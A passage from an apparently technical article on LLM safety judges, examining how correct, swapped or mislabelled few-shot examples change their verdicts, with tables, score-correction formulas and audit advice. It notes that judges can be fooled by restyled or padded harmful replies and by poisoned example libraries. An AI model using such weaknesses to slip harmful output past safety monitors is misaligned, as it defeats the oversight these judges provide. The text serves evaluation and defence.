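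GPT-3.5 Turbo did change noticeably. It correctly identified 70.8% of the replies that fulfilled a request, up from 54.1%, but the share of refusals it identified fell from 94.3% to 89.3%. A bias towards the most common label would probably have had the opposite effect, because about 70% of the human labels were refusals. The examples seem to have broadened what it counted as fulfilling a request, though the texts alone could have contributed.

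The labels probably had little to do with the sharp drop in the three small models' scores. The six extra replies, some of them harmful, may have made the models decline to judge more often. *SORRY-Bench* reports that small models often react to the harmful request and decline to judge, and it counts each missing verdict as a disagreement with the human label. With examples, Gemma was right on only 20.6% of refusals and 8.8% of fulfilled requests, while guessing would have been right on about half of each. The untuned version of Gemma, which has no safety training, scored 0.639 with the same kind of examples, and untuned Mistral scored 0.714.

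Because the labels were always correct, these results can't show whether a judge would have followed wrong ones. A judge could have improved either by copying the labels or by using the replies only to understand the task. The toxicity and Llama Guard studies below have the same limitation.

### Does it matter which examples the developer picks?

Most judge prompts use a fixed set of examples instead of retrieving new ones for each item. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Learning from Disagreement*, studied how to choose such a set for detecting sexism, hate speech and offensive language. They tested six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on five datasets of social media posts. Every prompt that included examples had ten toxic and ten non-toxic ones.

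They chose the examples at random or by how much the human annotators had disagreed about them, measured by a score called entropy. One set came from around the median entropy and another from the top of the ranking. They also tried each set with all the non-toxic examples first and in shuffled order. Performance is measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic posts. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, their published scores come to:

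| Examples | Non-toxic first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.675 |
| Around the median disagreement | 0.683 | 0.676 |
| Most disagreement | 0.667 | 0.681 |

Without examples, the average was 0.572. Adding 20 examples raised it by about 10 points, while the choice and order of the examples changed it by less than 2. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco recommend examples whose entropy is near the median, which they call ambiguous. But in four of the five datasets the median entropy was below 0.08, on a scale that reaches about 0.69, so annotators had largely agreed on many of these posts.

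The most disputed examples are more relevant to wrong labels, since their labels are the ones a second annotator would be most likely to reject. Using them instead of random examples changed the average by less than 1 point in either order. This is weak evidence that doubtful labels did little harm, because the disputed posts also differ from random ones in their text, and a borderline example can be useful even if its label is debatable.

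Examples may have produced much of the 10-point gain by showing models the answer format. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco counted every unusable answer as non-toxic, and without examples Qwen2.5-72B gave unusable answers in up to 84% of cases. With examples, its macro-F1 on one dataset rose from 0.350 to about 0.80, probably more because it followed the format than because it judged toxicity better.

Llama 3 70B, the best model without examples, gained much less. It averaged 0.693 without examples and between 0.700 and 0.721 with them. On the dataset of tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and COVID-19, five of the six example sets lowered its score. Like GPT-4o in the refusal test, it could already do most of the task without help. Since correct examples improved its average so little, mislabelled ones might not lower it much either, but only a test with altered labels can confirm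 that.

In *Can LLMs Recognize Toxicity?*, Koh, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether models recognise different kinds of toxicity zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples. Such a test can show what a model already understands, but not how it responds to examples.

### Moderation models that take a policy at run time

Examples can also help a specialised judge adapt to a policy it was not trained on. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with category descriptions and two to four examples per category. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.856.

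It is unclear how much of the last gain came from the examples, because the prompt with examples may also have added descriptions. Inan and colleagues' results table mentions descriptions only for that prompt, but their text suggests that the previous prompt had short descriptions too. The prompt may also have contained far more examples than the two to four that Alloula and colleagues used. OpenAI's tool has 11 categories, so a prompt covering all of them would contain 22 to 44 examples.

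Llama Guard learned to respond to a list of categories rather than to demonstrations. In some of the training prompts, Inan and colleagues removed the categories that an item violated and changed its label to safe, so the model had to learn that the same text can be safe or unsafe depending on the policy. In Class-RAG's training, the label depended on the examples instead, which may be why the model relies on them so heavily.

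A judge trained on one list of categories may apply another poorly. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested five specialised judges on custom criteria, such as whether a reply could damage a brand. Each did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model of similar size to most of them. Llama Guard 3 applied the criteria only partially, and Google's ShieldGemma models performed close to chance.

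Biskupski and Kleber also compared five kinds of prompt with 37 general-purpose models. Extra guidance, including examples of how to judge, helped most of the larger models but few of the smaller ones. They did not test the examples separately from the rest of the guidance, so the result does not show what the examples contributed. The test set was also small, with 534 items labelled by one person, and some of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, date from 2024 and are older than the paper's date suggests.

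Newer moderation models can take both a policy and examples when they run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two versions of one such model, 120b and 20b. According to *Download gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on Hugging Face*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's instructions, the model should base its decision on both the policy's labels and the examples in the prompt. This works when the two agree, but the instruction doesn't specify which to follow if a label-swapped example contradicts the policy.

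## What does following misleading examples reveal about a judge?

If a judge's accuracy falls when the labels on its examples are swapped, the labels probably affected its verdicts, but the judge was not necessarily wrong to use them. To interpret the fall, the tester needs to know whether correct labels improved the judge's accuracy and whether the judge's instructions gave it a reason to trust the examples.

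### Four combinations of results

Suppose correct demonstrations "help" if the judge is more accurate with them than without any, and swapped demonstrations "harm" if the judge is less accurate with them than with correct ones. There are then four possible results:

| Correct examples | Swapped examples | Likeliest interpretation | Rival interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Harm | The judge learns from the labels | Correct examples teach it only the format, and contradictory ones confuse it |
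| Help | No harm | It uses the examples to recognise the task and the format | It uses labels selectively and rejects those that contradict the policy |
| No help | Harm | It follows labels but had little room to improve | Any examples disturb it, and reversed ones disturb it more |
| No help | No harm | Its prior or the written policy determines the verdict | There were too few examples, or it cannot do the task at all |

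When correct examples raise a judge's accuracy and swapped ones lower it, comparing the swapped score with the score without examples shows how much harm the swap does. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate without examples and 86% accurate with correct ones. If the swap lowers its accuracy to 80%, it has lost only the gain from the correct examples. If the swap lowers it to 60%, the judge is getting items wrong that it gets right without examples. The half-wrong control described earlier can then show whether the judge is following the labels or is just confused.

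If correct examples help and swapped ones do no harm, the judge may just be recognising the task. An ideal judge would produce the same result, because it would learn from labels on points that the policy leaves open and disregard labels that contradict the policy. The tester can distinguish the two by adding a labelled example of a house rule that the policy doesn't mention, such as the game forum's rule that naming a cheating tool counts as advertising it. Only a judge that uses labels will apply the rule to new posts.

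Two of the averages that Alloula and colleagues report are close to this pattern. On MultilingualPrompts, a set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the average F1 was 0.68 without examples, 0.71 with correct examples and 0.69 with examples whose labels were swapped. On NovelPrompts, whose English requests mention slang and events from after July 2025, the figures were 0.57, 0.59 and 0.58. Swapping the labels lowered F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02, but that was half or more of the small gain from correct examples, so the labels may account for much of what the examples contributed. These fractions are very rough because the scores are rounded to two decimals.

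Swapped labels can harm a judge that is already close to fully accurate, even though correct labels do not help it. If the judge is 96% accurate without examples, correct labels can add at most 4 points. But if it follows swapped labels on a quarter of the items, its accuracy falls to 73%. Class-RAG, the Meta system that retrieves labelled examples, is an extreme case. Its accuracy collapsed when the labels were swapped, although the task was easy without examples.

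On SORRY-Bench, too, swapped examples lowered the average F1 and correct ones did not raise it. The average was 0.69 without examples, 0.65 with correct ones and 0.57 with swapped ones. Alloula and colleagues trace the low score with swapped labels to a few judges, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Tiny Aya and Command A. These judges also performed worst, so they had plenty of room to improve, and a ceiling cannot explain why correct examples did not help. They may simply be fragile, or they may have relied on the examples more because SORRY-Bench counts a reply as unsafe if it complies with the request, which differs slightly from the notion of safety that models learn in training.

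If neither kind of example has an effect, the judge may still learn reversed labels from a longer prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed labels in a financial sentiment task than to adopt a persona. A tester who finds no effect with four examples should therefore try 16 or 32 before concluding that mislabelled examples don't affect the judge. The tester should leave out any judge whose accuracy without examples is close to chance.

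### Is following the labels a mistake?

The swapped labels are wrong by the tester's standard, but the judge has no access to that standard, and a real developer might have chosen them on purpose. For example, a forum for people who test anti-cheat software might welcome working cheats and remove complaints about cheaters as off-topic. The swapped labels from the game-forum prompt would be correct on that forum.

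OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard supports reading examples as part of the policy rather than as illustrations of it, because it divides a policy prompt into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. On this reading, a judge that follows swapped labels is complying with the developer's policy, and the developer is responsible for the mistake.

Some judges may have no policy except past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, liken this to common law, in which courts rely on earlier rulings, and written rules to civil law. They tested both approaches on posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of posts, the best F1 was 0.60 with written rules and 0.59 with past decisions, so past decisions can guide a judge about as well as rules do. But the experiment did not give a judge rules and past decisions that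 conflicted, so it does not show which a judge should follow when they do.

In the usual label-swap test, the prompt states what is unsafe and two to four examples contradict it. This conflict is the best argument for calling label-following a failure, because if the judge follows the examples, the developer cannot rely on the written policy. The mistake is also more serious for some content. A label that permits game cheats could reflect a rule the developer chose, but one that permits sexual material about children is almost certainly an error, and a good judge should treat it as one.

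OpenAI's guide advises developers to state which policy takes precedence in a conflict, and the same advice could apply when examples conflict with the written rules. If the prompt says that the rules override the examples, a judge that still follows swapped labels has failed to follow an instruction. Otherwise, it is partly a matter of opinion which the judge should follow.

### Is ignoring them a strength?

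A judge that keeps its verdicts after a swap may have checked the labels against the policy and rejected them, or it may be unable to apply any standard except the one it learned in training. The second explanation is realistic because Alloula and colleagues found low steerability: judges' verdicts changed too little when the written policy changed. On MultilingualPrompts, judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when the new policies required them to change more than 15%.

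The rewording test by Weng and colleagues leaves the same doubt, because a judge that ignored the policy would pass it. They remove that doubt by also switching from a strict policy to a lenient one, and a label-swap test needs a similar second part.

Developers also need judges that can let harmful-looking content through when their policy allows it. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a family of moderation models for text and images, argues that such models must learn when a risk falls outside the active policy. SingGuard's accuracy under changing policies was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. Training evidently can improve this ability, but about a quarter of SingGuard's verdicts were still wrong.

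### Three conditions that separate the readings

The tester can distinguish compliance from copying, and robustness from rigidity, by running the swapped demonstrations with three other instructions:

- no written policy;
- a policy under which the swapped labels are correct;
- the original policy with a warning that some example labels may be wrong and that the policy takes precedence.

Four simple kinds of judge would respond as follows:

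| How the judge decides | Original policy | No policy | Policy that matches the swap | Original policy with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the policy first and uses examples where it is silent | Keeps its verdicts | Follows the labels | Follows the labels | Keeps its verdicts |
| Treats the examples as the developer's policy | Follows the labels | Follows the labels | Follows the labels | Keeps its verdicts |
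| Copies the labels regardless | Follows the labels | Follows the labels | Follows the labels | Follows the labels |
| Applies only its prior | Keeps its verdicts | Keeps its verdicts | Keeps its verdicts | Keeps its verdicts |

The original test cannot distinguish the first kind of judge from the last, or the second from the third. The warning distinguishes the second from the third, because only a judge that treated the labels as policy has a reason to stop following them. The matching policy distinguishes the first from the last, because a judge that keeps its old verdicts even when the policy and the examples both call for new ones is resisting out of rigidity.

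Verdicts are harder to interpret when the judge has no written policy, because the ordinary meanings of SAFE and UNSAFE still conflict with the swapped labels. Testing without a policy is most informative for content that is harmless outside the developer's product, such as speed tricks in a game.

Each condition also needs a comparison. The tester should run the matching policy without examples, because the policy alone may change the verdicts. The tester should also add the warning to the prompt with correct labels, to check whether it protects against bad examples only by making the judge ignore all examples.

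Real judges will rarely fit one row completely. A judge might follow the labels when an item uses slang it doesn't know, but follow its prior when the item involves violence. The tester should therefore count the items that fit each pattern, not just name the judge's type.

### What resistance does not show

A judge that answers SAFE to everything is useless, but it resists misleading examples perfectly because swapping their labels never changes its verdict. Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between their judges' susceptibility, steerability and agreement with human labels, so each has to be measured separately. With only 13 judges, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so weaker correlations may exist.

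A judge that resists wrong labels may still misjudge unfamiliar replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested four specialised judges on replies that various attack methods had drawn from four models. The judges' accuracy was often close to chance and depended on the combination of attack and model. Judges could be wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so a vote among several judges is not a reliable remedy.

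The result doesn't mean that these judges are guessing in ordinary use, because people labelled only the replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which any judge should get right. But the flagged replies determine how successful an attack appears to be.

A reply's style can also mislead a judge. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite replies as stories, human labels stayed the same, but some judges missed many more of the harmful replies. The judge that was most accurate on the original replies was also one of the easiest to fool by adding harmless text to a harmful reply. Neither experiment varied the demonstrations, so a judge could pass a label-swap test and still have both problems.

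### How a change in the judge alters a published score

Safety benchmarks usually report the share of a model's replies that the judge labels unsafe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how this measured rate depends on the judge's errors. In terms of unsafe replies, their formula is

measured rate = (true rate × detection rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

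The detection rate is the share of unsafe replies that the judge labels UNSAFE, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe replies that it labels UNSAFE. Suppose that 30% of a model's replies are truly unsafe and that the judge detects 85% of them, with 5% false alarms. Then someone adds poor examples to the judge's prompt, and detection falls to 70%. For 1,000 replies:

| | Original prompt | With poor examples |
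|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies detected | 255 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
| Safe replies labelled UNSAFE | 35 of 700 | 35 of 700 |
| Measured rate | 29% | 24.5% |

The tested model appears 4.5 points safer even though its replies have not changed. In a live filter, the same change in the judge's verdicts would let through 90 unsafe replies instead of 45.

The original 29% is close to the true rate partly by luck, because the 35 false alarms nearly cancel out the 45 missed replies. The same kind of cancellation can hide the effect of bad examples. If detection falls to 70% while false alarms rise to 80 in 700, the measured rate is still 29%. Swapped labels can easily raise both error rates, so a stable benchmark score is not evidence that the examples are harmless.

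When few replies are unsafe, false alarms make up most of the reported unsafe rate. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% of their random Bluesky posts to be unsafe. At that rate, the original judge in the example would flag 7.2% of posts, and the judge with poor examples would flag 6.8%. The published figure would barely change, even though the judge's detection rate would fall by 15 percentage points and it would miss twice as many harmful posts.

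Comparisons between models can go wrong if the examples in the judge's prompt change between tests. Suppose that model A's true rate of unsafe responses is 30% and the original judge reports 29%. Model B's true rate is 33%, but the tester scores it with the misleading examples in the prompt. Its measured rate is about 26%, so the less safe model looks safer. The order would be right if the tester used the same prompt for both models, even the one with the misleading examples, and the judge's error rates were the same for both.

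### Correcting the score

A tester who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With poor examples in the prompt, the corrected rate is (0.245 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 30%. If the tester still uses the old detection rate of 85%, the result is 24.4%, slightly worse than the uncorrected 24.5%. The tester therefore has to measure the error rates on human-labelled replies that the judge scored with its current examples.

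In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) also warns against reusing error rates across tested models. Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.80 for the original judge in the example and 0.65 with the poor examples. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In Fiedler's test of answers to biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model is worse.

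The correction also adds uncertainty. With error rates estimated from 100 unsafe and 100 safe replies, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of about 4.6 points for the original judge and about 6.2 points with the poor examples. These figures leave out the uncertainty from the test set. Both margins are larger than the 4.5-point shift that the examples caused, so running both prompts on the same replies is a more efficient way to look for such a shift.

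Schwinn and colleagues correct attack success rates more simply, multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its UNSAFE verdicts that are right. In one of their comparisons, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after correction. The method removes false alarms but does not add back the harm the judge missed, so in the example it would turn 29% into 25.5%, further from the true rate of 30%.

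### When to leave examples out

Examples are worth including only if they improve the judge on human-labelled items by more than the noise between runs and draws. In Alloula and colleagues' experiment, examples produced a small average gain on two datasets and an average loss on the third, so a developer should not assume that they help.

The developer can also weigh the gain against the risk of wrong labels. If correct examples raise accuracy by g points and a bad set lowers it by l points compared with no examples, they pay off on average only if the chance of a bad set is below

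g / (g + l)

With a gain of 2 points and a loss of 8, that chance is 20%. A developer who measures l on a set with all four labels swapped will be too cautious, because most bad sets in practice contain only one wrong label. For a live filter, the calculation should also weight missed harm and false alarms separately.

If an example is meant to convey a local rule, writing the rule down first is usually better. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. The longest policy slowed Gemma 4, an open model, only from about 61 to 49 posts a minute. Their best approach using past decisions was no more accurate than written rules, but it made open models over six times slower and roughly tripled the cost and time for the largest commercial models.

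Examples are still useful when a rule is hard to put into words or the judge keeps misapplying it. If they only need to show the answer format, clear-cut items are enough, and wrong labels on them are easier to spot.

### How to audit the examples

A second person should label each example using the current policy, without seeing the existing label, and name the rule that supports their decision. If the two labels differ, the developer should correct or remove the example. If they agree but no written rule supports them, the example in effect adds an unwritten rule, and the developer should decide whether to write it into the policy.

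The developer can next find out which examples have the most influence by reversing one safe and one unsafe label at a time, which keeps the label balance. Two examples of each kind give four such pairs. Running the original prompt and these four versions twice on 200 items takes 2,000 calls. If the two versions that reverse a particular example's label change far more verdicts than the others, that example deserves the closest check.

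The developer should repeat the audit whenever the policy, the judge or the examples change. If the system retrieves examples for each item, the developer should also review every new entry in the library, because one mislabelled example can affect the verdicts on all the items that resemble it.

### Which judge suits which use?

Alloula and colleagues recommend a susceptible judge for tasks that depend on new information, such as spotting misinformation about current events. They recommend a steerable judge for applying a company's own policy or a particular culture's standards. Agreement with human labels is enough to choose a judge by only if the developer is content with the model's built-in standard.

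Judges that changed more verdicts in response to helpful information also tended to change more in response to misleading information. Explanations of new slang and events raised Command A's F1 on NovelPrompts by 0.19, but Command A was also one of the judges whose performance on SORRY-Bench fell when the examples' labels were swapped. Such a judge is a reasonable choice if trusted staff write everything in its prompt. If examples can be added automatically from users' reports, a more resistant judge is safer.

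A specialised safety judge can be worse at applying a developer's policy than the general-purpose model it was made from. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while its base model had 0.44. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Judges trained to take a policy as input do better, though their accuracy can still be low. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model reached 46.3% accuracy in a test with multiple policies, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

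A judge's results on one task are a poor predictor of its results on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst of Alloula and colleagues' judges on MultilingualPrompts and the best on NovelPrompts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. A developer therefore has to test candidate judges on the language, content and policy of the intended product.

Benchmark scoring mainly compares models under a fixed policy, so a judge with a high and stable Youden's J is more useful than an adaptable one. The simplest choice is often to omit examples and keep the prompt unchanged throughout the comparison.

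### What to report

Weng and colleagues propose a Judge Card, a short record published with a benchmark's results. It includes the judge's exact version, the date of the audit, the number of repeated runs and the method for extracting verdicts from its answers. A judge that uses examples needs a few more entries:

- the full text, labels, order and source of the examples, or the retrieval method and library version;
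- detection and false-alarm rates without examples, with correct ones and with swapped ones, with confidence intervals;
- flip rates in each direction, next to the repeat-run floor;
- the results with no policy, with a policy that matches the swap and with a warning;
- the measured rate of unsafe replies before and after correction, with the number of human labels behind the correction.

Separate detection and false-alarm rates are more useful than a single accuracy figure because readers can put them into the formula with the rate of unsafe content they expect in their own product. If a benchmark's examples change between editions, its maintainers should also rescore older models' saved replies with the new prompt. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the models have become safer or the judge has become more lenient.
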